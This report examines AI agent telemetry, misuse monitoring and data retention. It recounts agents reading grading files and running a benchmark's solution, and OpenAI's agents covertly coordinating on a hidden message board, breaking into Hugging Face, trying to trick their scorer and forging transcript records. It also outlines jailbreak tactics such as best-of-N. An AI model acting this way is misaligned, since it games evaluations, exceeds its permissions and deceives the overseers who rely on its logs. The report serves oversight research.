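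In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the benchmark's tests, so checking only the answers would have revealed nothing wrong. Two of the paper's authors inspected AgentSpy's reports on these combinations and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of them (18%). In six of the 16, all with DeepSeek's model, the agent had read the files used to grade it. In 15 of the 88, the agent had reached its answer without some or all of the guidance, and in two of those 15 it had run the benchmark's own solution.

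The share of individual runs with such activity may be lower than 18%, because a combination counted if even one of its three runs contained it. The two inspectors disagreed on only two of the 88 combinations, but they used a strict definition of "unrelated". In one case they counted, an agent that had to find fake references in a bibliography tried a web search when other lookups failed. Many employers would be happy with that, but less happy with a case the paper cites from OpenAI's disclosures, in which an agent uploaded data to a public website without permission just to get a link it could cite.

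AgentSpy also uses fixed rules to detect attacks. The rules cover reading passwords and keys, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running programs from untrusted places or gaining extra privileges, and connecting to hosts that aren't on an approved list. A single system call can trigger an alert without a language model having to interpret it.

For this test, Bühler and colleagues chose one example from each of five categories of attack, all of which hide a harmful script among the agent's helper files. They ran each task five times with an instruction to use the script and five times without it, for 50 runs. GPT-5.1 Codex Max carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that contained the instruction. AgentSpy detected 14 of those 18 attacks and raised no alert in the other 32 runs.

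All four missed attacks were backdoors. The script added an attacker's address to the settings of a code project, so that the agent might later send code there. The change was inside the agent's permitted workspace and the agent never used the address, so no rule applied. A custom rule could catch this attack, but only if someone anticipated it.

The test used one example per category and a single agent program, so it shows that the approach can work but not how often it would catch attacks in general. Any slowdown looks small. Bühler and colleagues found no significant difference in speed, but with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a large one.

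An employer that recorded system calls on Priya's own laptop would also learn much more about her. AgentSpy runs the agent in a separate machine and records only system calls from the agent's user account and the programs the agent starts, so it can leave out Priya's music, messages and browsing. But coding agents usually run with their user's privileges, and a monitor that covered her whole account would record her activity along with the agent's.

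### The alerts before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. Both companies had telemetry, and OpenAI had received its first relevant alert two weeks earlier.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. OpenAI reports that its staff traced the scanning to a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym and found that agents were using an internal server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, a second alert led OpenAI to take the server offline after the agents' activity had overloaded it. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents were inside Hugging Face's systems four days later.

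Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The monitoring tools worked on both occasions, but according to OpenAI, the managers in charge of incident response did not realise how significant the message board was.

Hugging Face detected the attack independently. It uses a language model to separate real threats from routine noise in its security telemetry, and according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this system flagged the break-in. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later timeline, in which investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used.

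Hugging Face could therefore reconstruct much of what the intruders did, but it didn't know whose agents they were. The agents had used real users' logins, so the user field pointed to the wrong people. The companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigation also found the name of an OpenAI server.

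### What METR could establish

OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine its records on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

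The board contained more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers could trace how the agents divided the work by matching messages to transcripts. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

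To check how complete their records were, the researchers also picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts lacked some steps, often because the agent's working environment had reset. Agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere, though probably only a small minority.

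The agents' written reasoning changed the likely explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Many had already decided that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no solution to steal. OpenAI's report still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Hugging Face's logs would look much the same either way, so choosing between the explanations depends on how far one trusts the agents' written reasoning.

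### What the records could not settle

The transcripts did not record when individual actions happened, so the researchers had to estimate the times, and they checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They never found out why a large number of agents stopped at once early on 12 July. They also could not query the research model, and OpenAI's terms excluded what had happened in training since May and what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

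At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false records in which an agent appeared to run one command while the computer ran another. The same method could make Priya's trace show "48 tests passed" for tests that never ran. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to recognise, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's examples, which come from transcripts OpenAI supplied. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own, so neither document resolves the conflict.

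Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. This cost about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. Reconstructing how hundreds of agents worked together was expensive, although scanning logs for a known warning sign can be very cheap.

GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and elsewhere reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which made some deceptive behaviour look innocent. And it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed them.

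OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and evaluations of its frontier models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that judgement with hindsight. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in and didn't prevent it, so the duty to pause may matter more than the faster alert.

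### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Much of the policy debate about agent records goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan, Ezell and colleagues, which examined three measures. Agent identifiers would let people know which system they are dealing with. Real-time monitoring would flag problems while the agent is still working, and activity logs would let people investigate afterwards. Chan and colleagues also considered how these measures could damage privacy and concentrate power.

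In Priya's case, an identifier on the email would let Tom see that an agent had sent it and on whose behalf. A real-time monitor might hold back the sentence about the hospital until Priya approved it. Otherwise, she could use the log to find out later how Tom knew.

Activity logs are the most common form of agent telemetry. Agent programs such as Codex already write one for every task, and developers need them anyway to fix faults. Real-time monitoring has more gaps. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the agents its staff used for coding and paid less attention to research workloads, where the attack began.

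Agent identifiers seem to have made the least progress. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes that banks give each agent a unique identifier and keep an inventory that updates itself from telemetry, but this has been tried only in a simulation with 17 agents. An identifier used only inside one bank also doesn't help outsiders recognize an agent that contacts them. Even a universal scheme might not have helped Hugging Face, because an agent that uses someone else's login could also leave out its identifier or present a false one. To prevent that, a system outside the agent's control would have to attach the identifier to everything the agent sends.

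### Gaps, secrets and storage

Priya's trace ends when the email service accepts the message. If that service doesn't keep the trace's identifier, an investigator tracing what happened next has to match the two companies' records by time and recipient. This is easy for one email but much harder when an agent sends thousands. If the agent hands part of its work to another company's agent, Priya's employer may have no right to see the rest of the record.

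Anyone who can write to a log can add false entries, so a company should store the log where neither the agent nor an intruder on the agent's machine can change it. A model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Logs can also expose sensitive information. If the file in step 3 had contained the password to a customer database, the result field would have copied the password into the log, where more people might be able to read it. Software can remove text that looks like a password or a card number before it is logged, but it would be less likely to remove "I'm at the hospital tomorrow". A company that logs full content therefore has to protect the log as carefully as the most sensitive file its agents can open.

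The amount of storage a company needs depends heavily on what it keeps. At each model call, the software running the agent typically sends the whole conversation so far. If an agent makes 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the finished conversation is 100,000 tokens long, or about 0.4 megabytes at four bytes a token. But a log that saves the full input of every call will contain about 5 million tokens, or 20 megabytes. A company with 10,000 such tasks a day would accumulate 200 gigabytes of text daily, or about 4 gigabytes if it saved only what each call adds. Operating system records can grow even faster, so AgentSpy skips some of the most frequent system calls, such as those that manage memory or check the time.

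## Can a provider detect misuse without keeping customers' data?

A provider can check each prompt and answer while processing them and then delete both. This is enough to catch somebody who asks outright for ransomware. But an attacker can spread a task over many requests that look harmless one by one. Software can only detect this by comparing new requests with earlier ones, so somebody must store the earlier ones. For much of 2026, Anthropic and its business customers disagreed about who should store them.

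### What a single request can't show

In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites this attack as one reason to store prompts. If each version has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A filter that keeps no record of earlier prompts treats the 300th version like the first, but a system that keeps one could suspend the account after 20 versions, when the attacker's chance of having succeeded would be only 18%.

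An attacker can also split related questions across conversations. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may point to an attempted cyberattack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

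Stolen logins are even harder to detect, because a thief who has a bank's access key looks like the bank. The provider may be able to spot the thief only if the requests differ from what the bank's staff usually send, and it can't know what is usual without some record of past requests. A provider monitoring an agent may also need a record of earlier steps, because a command to delete old files may be fine unless the user told the agent three steps earlier to stop.

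### What has Anthropic found?

Anthropic has described several operations of this kind in its threat reports. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. The group split its attacks into small technical tasks and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company.

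A report from September 2026 describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the attackers divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A single agent's session would have shown an investigator only part of the attack.

These cases show that attackers spread their work out. They are weaker evidence about how long a provider must store data, or whose. Anthropic found the 2025 cases before it extended data storage to customers who had agreements against it. It has since mentioned thieves who used business customers' credentials, but has not said how many. A provider also cannot count the attacks it missed.

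### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier flags 99% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It flags 99 malicious accounts and about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 1% of the accounts it flags are malicious.

If a second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 89 malicious accounts and 100 honest ones remain flagged, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are correct. But the second check also dismisses about ten malicious accounts that the first had flagged.

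The calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, so an honest account wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than any other honest account to fail the second. In practice it often will be more likely. A penetration tester writes about break-ins for work, and the same words could cause both checks to flag the account. If the second check cleared only half of the false alarms, the provider would be left with about 5,000 honest accounts and 89 malicious ones.

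Two checks are more likely to be independent if they use different evidence. A second classifier similar to the first will probably make the same mistake on the same prompt. The account's other requests from that month might show that the user works for a security firm and tests only its clients' networks, but the provider can check them only if somebody has kept them.

Storing data can therefore protect some people's privacy as well as threaten it. If staff investigated every alarm from the first classifier, they would read private material from about 10,000 honest customers. A good automated second check would cut that number to 100. At ten minutes an account, the work would fall from about 1,700 hours to 32.

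The error rates in this example apply to whole accounts. If the classifier instead judged each request separately and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones, an honest user who sent 100 requests would have almost a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, again if the errors were independent. Among 10 million such users, about 950,000 would be flagged at least once.

Falling prices have made it practical to reread stored requests. A company that generates 100 million tokens a day and keeps them for 30 days has 3 billion tokens stored. At 2024 prices, a small model could have read them all for about $210 each day.

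### The 30-day rule

Many business customers had arranged zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers after processing. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its "covered models". Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes these as much more capable than earlier models and more dangerous if misused. The first two were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic added version 5.1 of each on 31 August and version 5.2 on 9 November.

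Anyone who used a covered model had to let Anthropic or a cloud host store their prompts and answers for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned businesses that this requirement overrode their existing agreements and that they could not opt out. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, or for customers who stayed with older models.

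Who holds the data depends on how the customer buys access, even within Amazon's cloud. If a company uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon keeps the stored data. If it uses Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product, Anthropic handles the data as it does for its direct customers.

Anthropic promised not to train its models on the stored data. By default, none of its staff can read stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process, for example when an automated system has flagged the content. A tamper-proof log records each access, and the reviewers can't suppress the entries.

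Such a log should discourage reviewers from looking up a celebrity or a competitor, but only if somebody else checks it. Eligible organisations can request a record of who has looked at their own data, so the people with the most reason to check can do so. They can also manage the encryption keys. Neither measure helps a customer whose harmless work keeps triggering the classifier, because the rules allow reviewers to read work that it flags.

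Anthropic normally deletes the data after 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and safety investigations. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* reports that the company can keep flagged content for up to two years. By the arithmetic above, most flagged content may well come from honest users.

The reason for choosing 30 days is also unclear. Anthropic argued that it had to store data for "a meaningful period of time", but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company did not argue for 30 days specifically. A patient attacker could wait more than 30 days between steps.

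### Customers object

Reuters reported on 10 June, citing The Verge, that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. Microsoft was worried about customer data and confidential information. Staff at Anthropic, a rival company, might read an employee's conversation if Anthropic's systems flagged it.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from DeepLearning.AI, says the foundation did not want to expose the puzzles. The rule therefore deprived the public of an independent test of the model.

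Banks, hospitals and law firms often accepted the security argument for monitoring, but they would have had to notify their customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules before another company could store their data. Some also handle material, such as privileged legal documents, that only certain people may see.

Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, predicted that Anthropic would change course because it would "see it in the revenue", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1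 launch addresses price and data retention*.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which keeps the 30-day requirement but lets customers hold the data themselves.

The customer sets up storage with a cloud company and controls the encryption keys, access rules and audit log. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the encrypted records can include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning. Metz reports that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which does occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks.

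If the software finds suspected misuse, it creates a report called a Safety Case. The report lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the suspicious transcripts, but not the prompts or answers. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the data behind it.

The customer may find an alert hard to investigate. According to Exame, the customer's staff can't read the encrypted safety records directly either. They would presumably have to look up the suspicious requests in the customer's own logs, so a customer with poor logs might be unable to check an alert. Help Net Security adds that the customer now has to find staff to handle the alerts.

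Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes work with more than 100 organisations, including the largest American banks. These companies already employ people to watch for insider threats, but a small firm with the same duty of confidentiality, such as a medical practice, might have nobody to read a Safety Case.

Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for internal business applications. The safety classifiers still checked requests in real time, but Anthropic had no stored content to search for longer patterns. This seems to conflict with its argument in June that effective monitoring required storage. However, Anthropic chose which customers were eligible, and it can withdraw the option if it sees misuse.

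A public beta of EFS opened on 23 November, twelve weeks after the announcement. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes EFS as a way to detect misuse while maintaining zero data retention. Zero retention applies to Anthropic, but the customer must still keep 30 days of data, which a thief might steal or a court might demand.

Not everyone can use EFS yet. Anthropic's page on covered models still describes a phased roll-out from autumn 2026, with support for Microsoft's cloud coming later. The Claude Platform version covers requests through Anthropic's main programming interface, but it does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or hosted-agent sessions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June rule still applies to subscribers who are not enterprise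 customers.

### How OpenAI's version works

OpenAI calls its system Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it roughly as follows:

1. A customer sends a request, and OpenAI's existing safety systems check it by itself.
2. The content stays in storage that the customer controls. In another version, it goes to OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.
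3. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests.
4. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, but no prompts or answers. The customer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI uses this limited signal to decide whether to act against the account.
6. The customer investigates in its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to share relevant material with OpenAI.

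OpenAI keeps images flagged because they may show child sexual abuse and has staff review them, even for customers with zero data retention. It does this because American law requires it to report apparent cases.

OpenAI's developer documentation from November adds a larger exception, called Safety Retention. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store the content its classifiers flag and let staff read it. OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, which is fair but also warns any customer that is misusing the models.

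Most customers have neither arrangement. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of its programming interface's use for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and the logs can include prompts and answers. Customers need OpenAI's approval for anything more private.

### When the customer is the suspect

Both systems rely on the customer to investigate, which works well if the customer is the victim. A bank that learns of strange requests made with one of its keys can ask the employee who normally uses it, and has a strong reason to cancel a stolen key quickly. It also wants to know if its own agent has started deleting things.

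The arrangement works badly if the attacker is the customer or the employee who receives the alerts, because the alert then goes to the suspect and the provider has little more than a label. In the base-rate example, a provider with 189 labels and no content couldn't tell the 89 malicious accounts from the 100 honest ones. It could close them all, leave them all open or ask the customers for evidence, which a guilty customer could withhold or forge.

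OpenAI's Safety Retention is one answer to this problem because it lets the company collect its own evidence. But it depends on what the customer does after receiving the notice, and a criminal can stop at that point.

Both companies reserve these arrangements for organisations they have vetted and approved, which reduces the risk. The proportion of criminals among a few thousand known businesses is probably lower than among 10 million accounts. But when fewer customers are criminals, a larger share of the alarms are false, and vetting a business doesn't prevent misuse by someone who later steals its key.

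Misuse spread across many customers is also harder to detect if each customer's data is stored separately under its own key. Distillers, for example, can spread their questions over thousands of accounts, and software that scans one store at a time will miss similarities between requests in different stores. A provider could compare alerts or other metadata from each store, though this might miss an attack that triggers no alert in any of them. Anthropic promises monitoring "across time and accounts", but its announcement leaves open whether this covers accounts that belong to different customers.

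### Looking for groups instead of people

Aggregate analysis can reveal some of these wider patterns without showing analysts the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic described an early system of this kind in *Clio*. A model briefly described each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model gave each group a title and a summary. Clio then discarded groups with too few conversations or users, and analysts saw only what remained.

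Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that produced spam to manipulate search results. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts' prompts were similar enough to reveal the network. Clio also helped identify false alarms. For instance, a classifier had flagged job seekers who wanted help with their own CVs, because CVs contain a lot of personal information.

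This method's minimum group size protects a person with an unusual medical question but also hides an attacker who works alone. Anthropic could lower the minimum for safety investigations, but this would reduce privacy. Clio also didn't remove the need to store conversations, since it had to analyse them, and Anthropic excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements from the analysis.

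A later system, described by Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Urania*, gives a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. For an analysis M, any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

When ε and δ are small, adding or removing one record hardly changes the result, so the result reveals very little about whether that record was included. This guarantee protects attackers as much as anyone else, so if the only sign of an attack is in one record, an analysis can't reliably reveal it without breaking the guarantee. Aggregate analysis is good for finding campaigns and correcting classifiers, but it can't replace checks on individual accounts.

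### Can hardware keep the provider out?

Software has to decrypt prompts before it can scan them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* therefore distinguishes between a promise that a company's employees can't see the data and a promise that its systems can't. When the two companies announced EFS and Private Safety Processing, they promised that their employees couldn't see the data but published few technical details to support this.

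Confidential computing, which can protect model weights from the operator of a machine, could also protect customers' prompts. The processor loads the safety software into protected memory, calculates a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a built-in key, a step known as remote attestation. The customer's computer releases the decryption key for the stored prompts only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches that of a version the customer trusts. The safety software can then read the prompts inside the protected memory and send out only an alert.

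Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods can support strong safety checks without routine human access. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are difficult because a provider may need to change its classifier every time attackers find a way around it. Each change produces a new fingerprint, and somebody has to check that the new version doesn't send out customers' prompts. Publishing the code would let customers check, but it would also help attackers.

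The doubts about whether commercial chips can withstand physical attack also apply here, because the provider or its cloud host usually houses the machine.

OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them, according to Metz. The Cloud Security Alliance has published an introduction to OpenPCC, a proposed standard with the same aim. OpenPCC would store no prompts and would make users anonymous. This would protect honest users very well, but a provider that can't link requests to the same user can't detect that somebody has tried 300 versions of the same request. Hidden processing is compatible with misuse detection only if a trusted program is allowed to keep a record of earlier requests.

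### How the designs compare

| Design | Who holds the content | Who can read it | What leads to human review | What it may miss | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention with single-request checks | Nobody after processing, with narrow exceptions | The provider's software, briefly | Suspected child abuse images, at OpenAI | Attacks spread over many requests | That the provider deletes the content |
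| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or a cloud host | Automated systems and approved reviewers | An automated flag, among other possible reasons | Attacks spaced over more than 30 days | The reviewers, and whoever checks their access log |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Anthropic's scanning software; the customer's staff through their own logs | A Safety Case, which the customer reviews | Guilty customers; perhaps patterns across customers | That the software sends out no content |
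| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | OpenAI's automated systems; the customer | An alert, which the customer reviews | Guilty customers; perhaps patterns across customers | That OpenAI receives only the category and severity |
| Aggregate analysis, as in Clio | The provider | A model; analysts see summaries | A suspicious group | Lone attackers and small groups | That the summaries leave out private details |
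| Confidential computing | Depends on the system around it | Only approved software | Depends on that software's rules | Whatever the software doesn't remember | The chipmaker, and whoever checked the code |

A customer mainly has to decide whom it trusts and what it can check. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Private Safety Processing is entirely feasible but hard to verify. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) advises buyers to ask what happens to logs, metadata and safety signals as well as to prompts. Metadata alone can reveal a lot. For example, a list of alerts marked "biological" with dates and account names might show a competitor what a drug company is working on.

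Customers can test some of the claims themselves. With the provider's agreement, a bank could spread a harmless imitation of an attack over several accounts and several days and see whether an alert arrives. It could also run a week of ordinary security work and count the false alarms. If the scanner runs in the bank's own cloud account, the bank may be able to measure how much data the scanner sends out, since an alert should be far smaller than the conversations behind it. The bank would find it much harder to check what the provider's systems keep while they answer a request. It needs an independent auditor for that, or hardware that can prove which software is running.

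## How can cheap monitoring be turned against the people it records?

Employers, governments and AI companies collect records for good reasons, but can later use them to rate, profile or punish people. Until recently, they rarely had enough staff to read everything they collected. In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier starts from the difference between surveillance and spying, and argues that AI is removing this limit.

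Surveillance records where people go, whom they talk to and what they buy, while spying, such as planting a bug, records what they say. Computers made surveillance cheap long ago, because phones track people's locations and credit cards track their purchases. Spying stayed expensive because somebody had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. A language model can now summarise them, and a company or government can run as many copies as it can pay for.

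Agent telemetry allows both. The times in Priya's trace gave away her working hours, and the text gave away her hospital visit.

Whoever keeps the records can also search them for past activity. Schneier's examples include finding everyone who has discussed a topic in the past month or plans to attend a protest, and working out who leads a group by tracing who passes on whose instructions. A company could start keeping logs in March to catch intruders, then use them in September to find out which employees had asked an agent about unions in April, even if it hadn't suspected them of anything at the time.

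### What would it cost to read everything?

Suppose an employer has 10,000 staff who each produce 5 million tokens of messages and agent logs a year, or 50 billion tokens in total. CloudPrice, a site that tracks model prices, lists Mistral Large 4 at $0.70 per million tokens read and $2.10 per million tokens written. Reading everything once would cost $35,000, or $3.50 per employee. If the model wrote one token of notes for every 20 it read, the notes would add about $5,000. With the smaller Mistral Small 4, which costs $0.15 and $0.60 on Mistral's price list, the reading and notes together would cost about $9,000.

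The same records contain 37.5 billion words, at three words for every four tokens. People who read 250 words a minute would need 2.5 million hours to read them, a year's work for 1,250 full-time readers, or one reader for every eight employees. At $20 an hour, the reading would cost $50 million. That expense used to protect employees' privacy even where no law or company policy did.

The calculation leaves out some costs. The employer pays for everything a reasoning model writes, which is far more than brief notes, and may have to pay for another reading to answer a new question. Hard questions cost much more. METR spent about $300 per transcript to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents had worked together.

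Companies that use agents heavily also produce far more text than the example assumes. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that Meta's staff used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million for each of the 85,000 employees the leaderboard tracked. Reading all of them once would cost $42 million at Mistral Large 4's price. Much of the total is probably repetition, because agents typically resend the whole conversation with each call, but reading everything could still be too expensive. An employer interested in one person or subject can search for it first and have the model read only the matches.

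The model will also make mistakes, but these discourage abuse less than they discourage honest monitoring. If it wrongly labels 1% of the 10,000 employees as disloyal, that is 100 people. A security team has a reason to reduce false alarms, because its own staff have to investigate them. A manager looking for people to dismiss may not investigate, and the employees may never learn about the label.

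A provider could refuse to let customers use its model this way, but Mistral has published the weights of Mistral Large 4, so an employer with suitable hardware could run the model privately.

### Rating staff by their logs

In the best-documented workplace cases, employers track how much their staff use AI. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reports that Amazon set targets for most of its developers and posted usage figures on internal leaderboards. Amazon took the leaderboards offline after the Financial Times reported in May that some workers were automating unnecessary tasks to climb the rankings. Microsoft made AI use a core measure in developers' appraisals, and Accenture tied senior staff's promotion prospects to it. The law firm Shoosmiths offered its staff a shared £1 million bonus if they sent a million prompts to Microsoft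 Copilot in a year.

It is less clear whether Meta evaluates developers on their AI usage. IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026) cites a report that the company's review platform would do so, but a Meta spokesperson replied that reviews depend on the tools' impact, not on how much people use them.

Employers count tokens because they pay for them and want to know whether the expense is worthwhile. Roy Akerman, a security executive at Silverfort, told IT Brew that he likes mandates because they encourage staff to use approved tools. Counting becomes harmful when a manager treats the count as evidence of how well someone does their job. One software engineer quoted by The Irish Times objected that he should be free to choose the best tool for his work without a penalty.

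Logs can also lead to people getting credit or blame for things they didn't do. An agent works under its user's account, so its mistakes may appear under the user's name. Akerman asked, "Who did that? Me, the AI agents, the copilot?" A monthly total can't show who did what, but a full trace could help.

Some employers already watch their staff more closely than this. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) describes American firms that monitor keystrokes or facial expressions to identify underperforming workers. A firm that also used models to read its employees' conversations with agents would move from surveillance to spying, in Schneier's terms. The cases at Amazon, Microsoft and Accenture involve counting, and don't show that any of the three has used models this way.

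### Does being watched change what people ask?

Counting people's queries changes what they ask, according to Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) in *When Less Is More*. They studied a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Many more people tried the assistant after the rule came in, but employees' monthly totals clustered around 200, and 31% of the queries repeated other queries or had nothing to do with work.

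The company later lowered the target to 100. Its branches made the change at different times, which allowed Gong and colleagues to estimate the effect. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the fall. The drop in useful queries was too small to distinguish from chance. Monthly sales rose by 7% among sales employees, which suggests that the higher target had been wasting their time.

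This is good evidence that a target makes people pad their usage, although it comes from a single company. The Decoder reports similar padding at Meta, where some employees left agents running for hours to increase their totals.

Schneier writes that people under constant surveillance conform and censor themselves, and he expects spying to make this worse, but he gives no measurements of his own. His claim is plausible, since an employee who knows managers can read her prompts might not ask an assistant how to report harassment. Gong and colleagues studied a target that rewarded people for asking more, so their results can't show how many questions people would avoid if they feared someone would read them.

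A company could test whether knowing that managers can read their prompts changes how often employees ask about health, pay or complaints. It could tell staff in some branches before others, then compare how often they asked about these topics. To protect the employees, software could count the questions by topic and report only the totals for each branch.

Whether employees hide or inflate their use of AI probably depends on what they think their managers want. The Irish Times reports that many workers hid their use after ChatGPT launched in 2022 because they feared it would look like cheating, while some now inflate it. Either way, a manager who relied on the records would have a poor idea of how much AI was helping.

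### Governments and their critics

Governments can do more harm than employers with the same information, because they can deport or prosecute people. Brookings reports that the US Department of Homeland Security confirmed it was using digital tools to analyse the social media posts of people applying for visas or green cards. The software was to look for "extremist" rhetoric or "antisemitic activity". Brookings asked how officials would define these terms and whether criticism of certain countries would fall under them.

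A second American case is disputed. Reuters quoted sources who said that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency about a plan to use AI to monitor staff for language hostile to President Trump or Elon Musk. The agency called the report "categorically false".

These cases involve social media posts and staff communications, not agent logs. But identifying hostility or extremism takes interpretation, which ordinary keyword searches do badly. SiliconANGLE (2025) points out that officials can ask a language model an open-ended question, such as who might fit a certain profile. This makes everyone in the records a possible suspect, whereas police in a democracy normally need grounds to investigate someone.

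### Anthropic and the Pentagon

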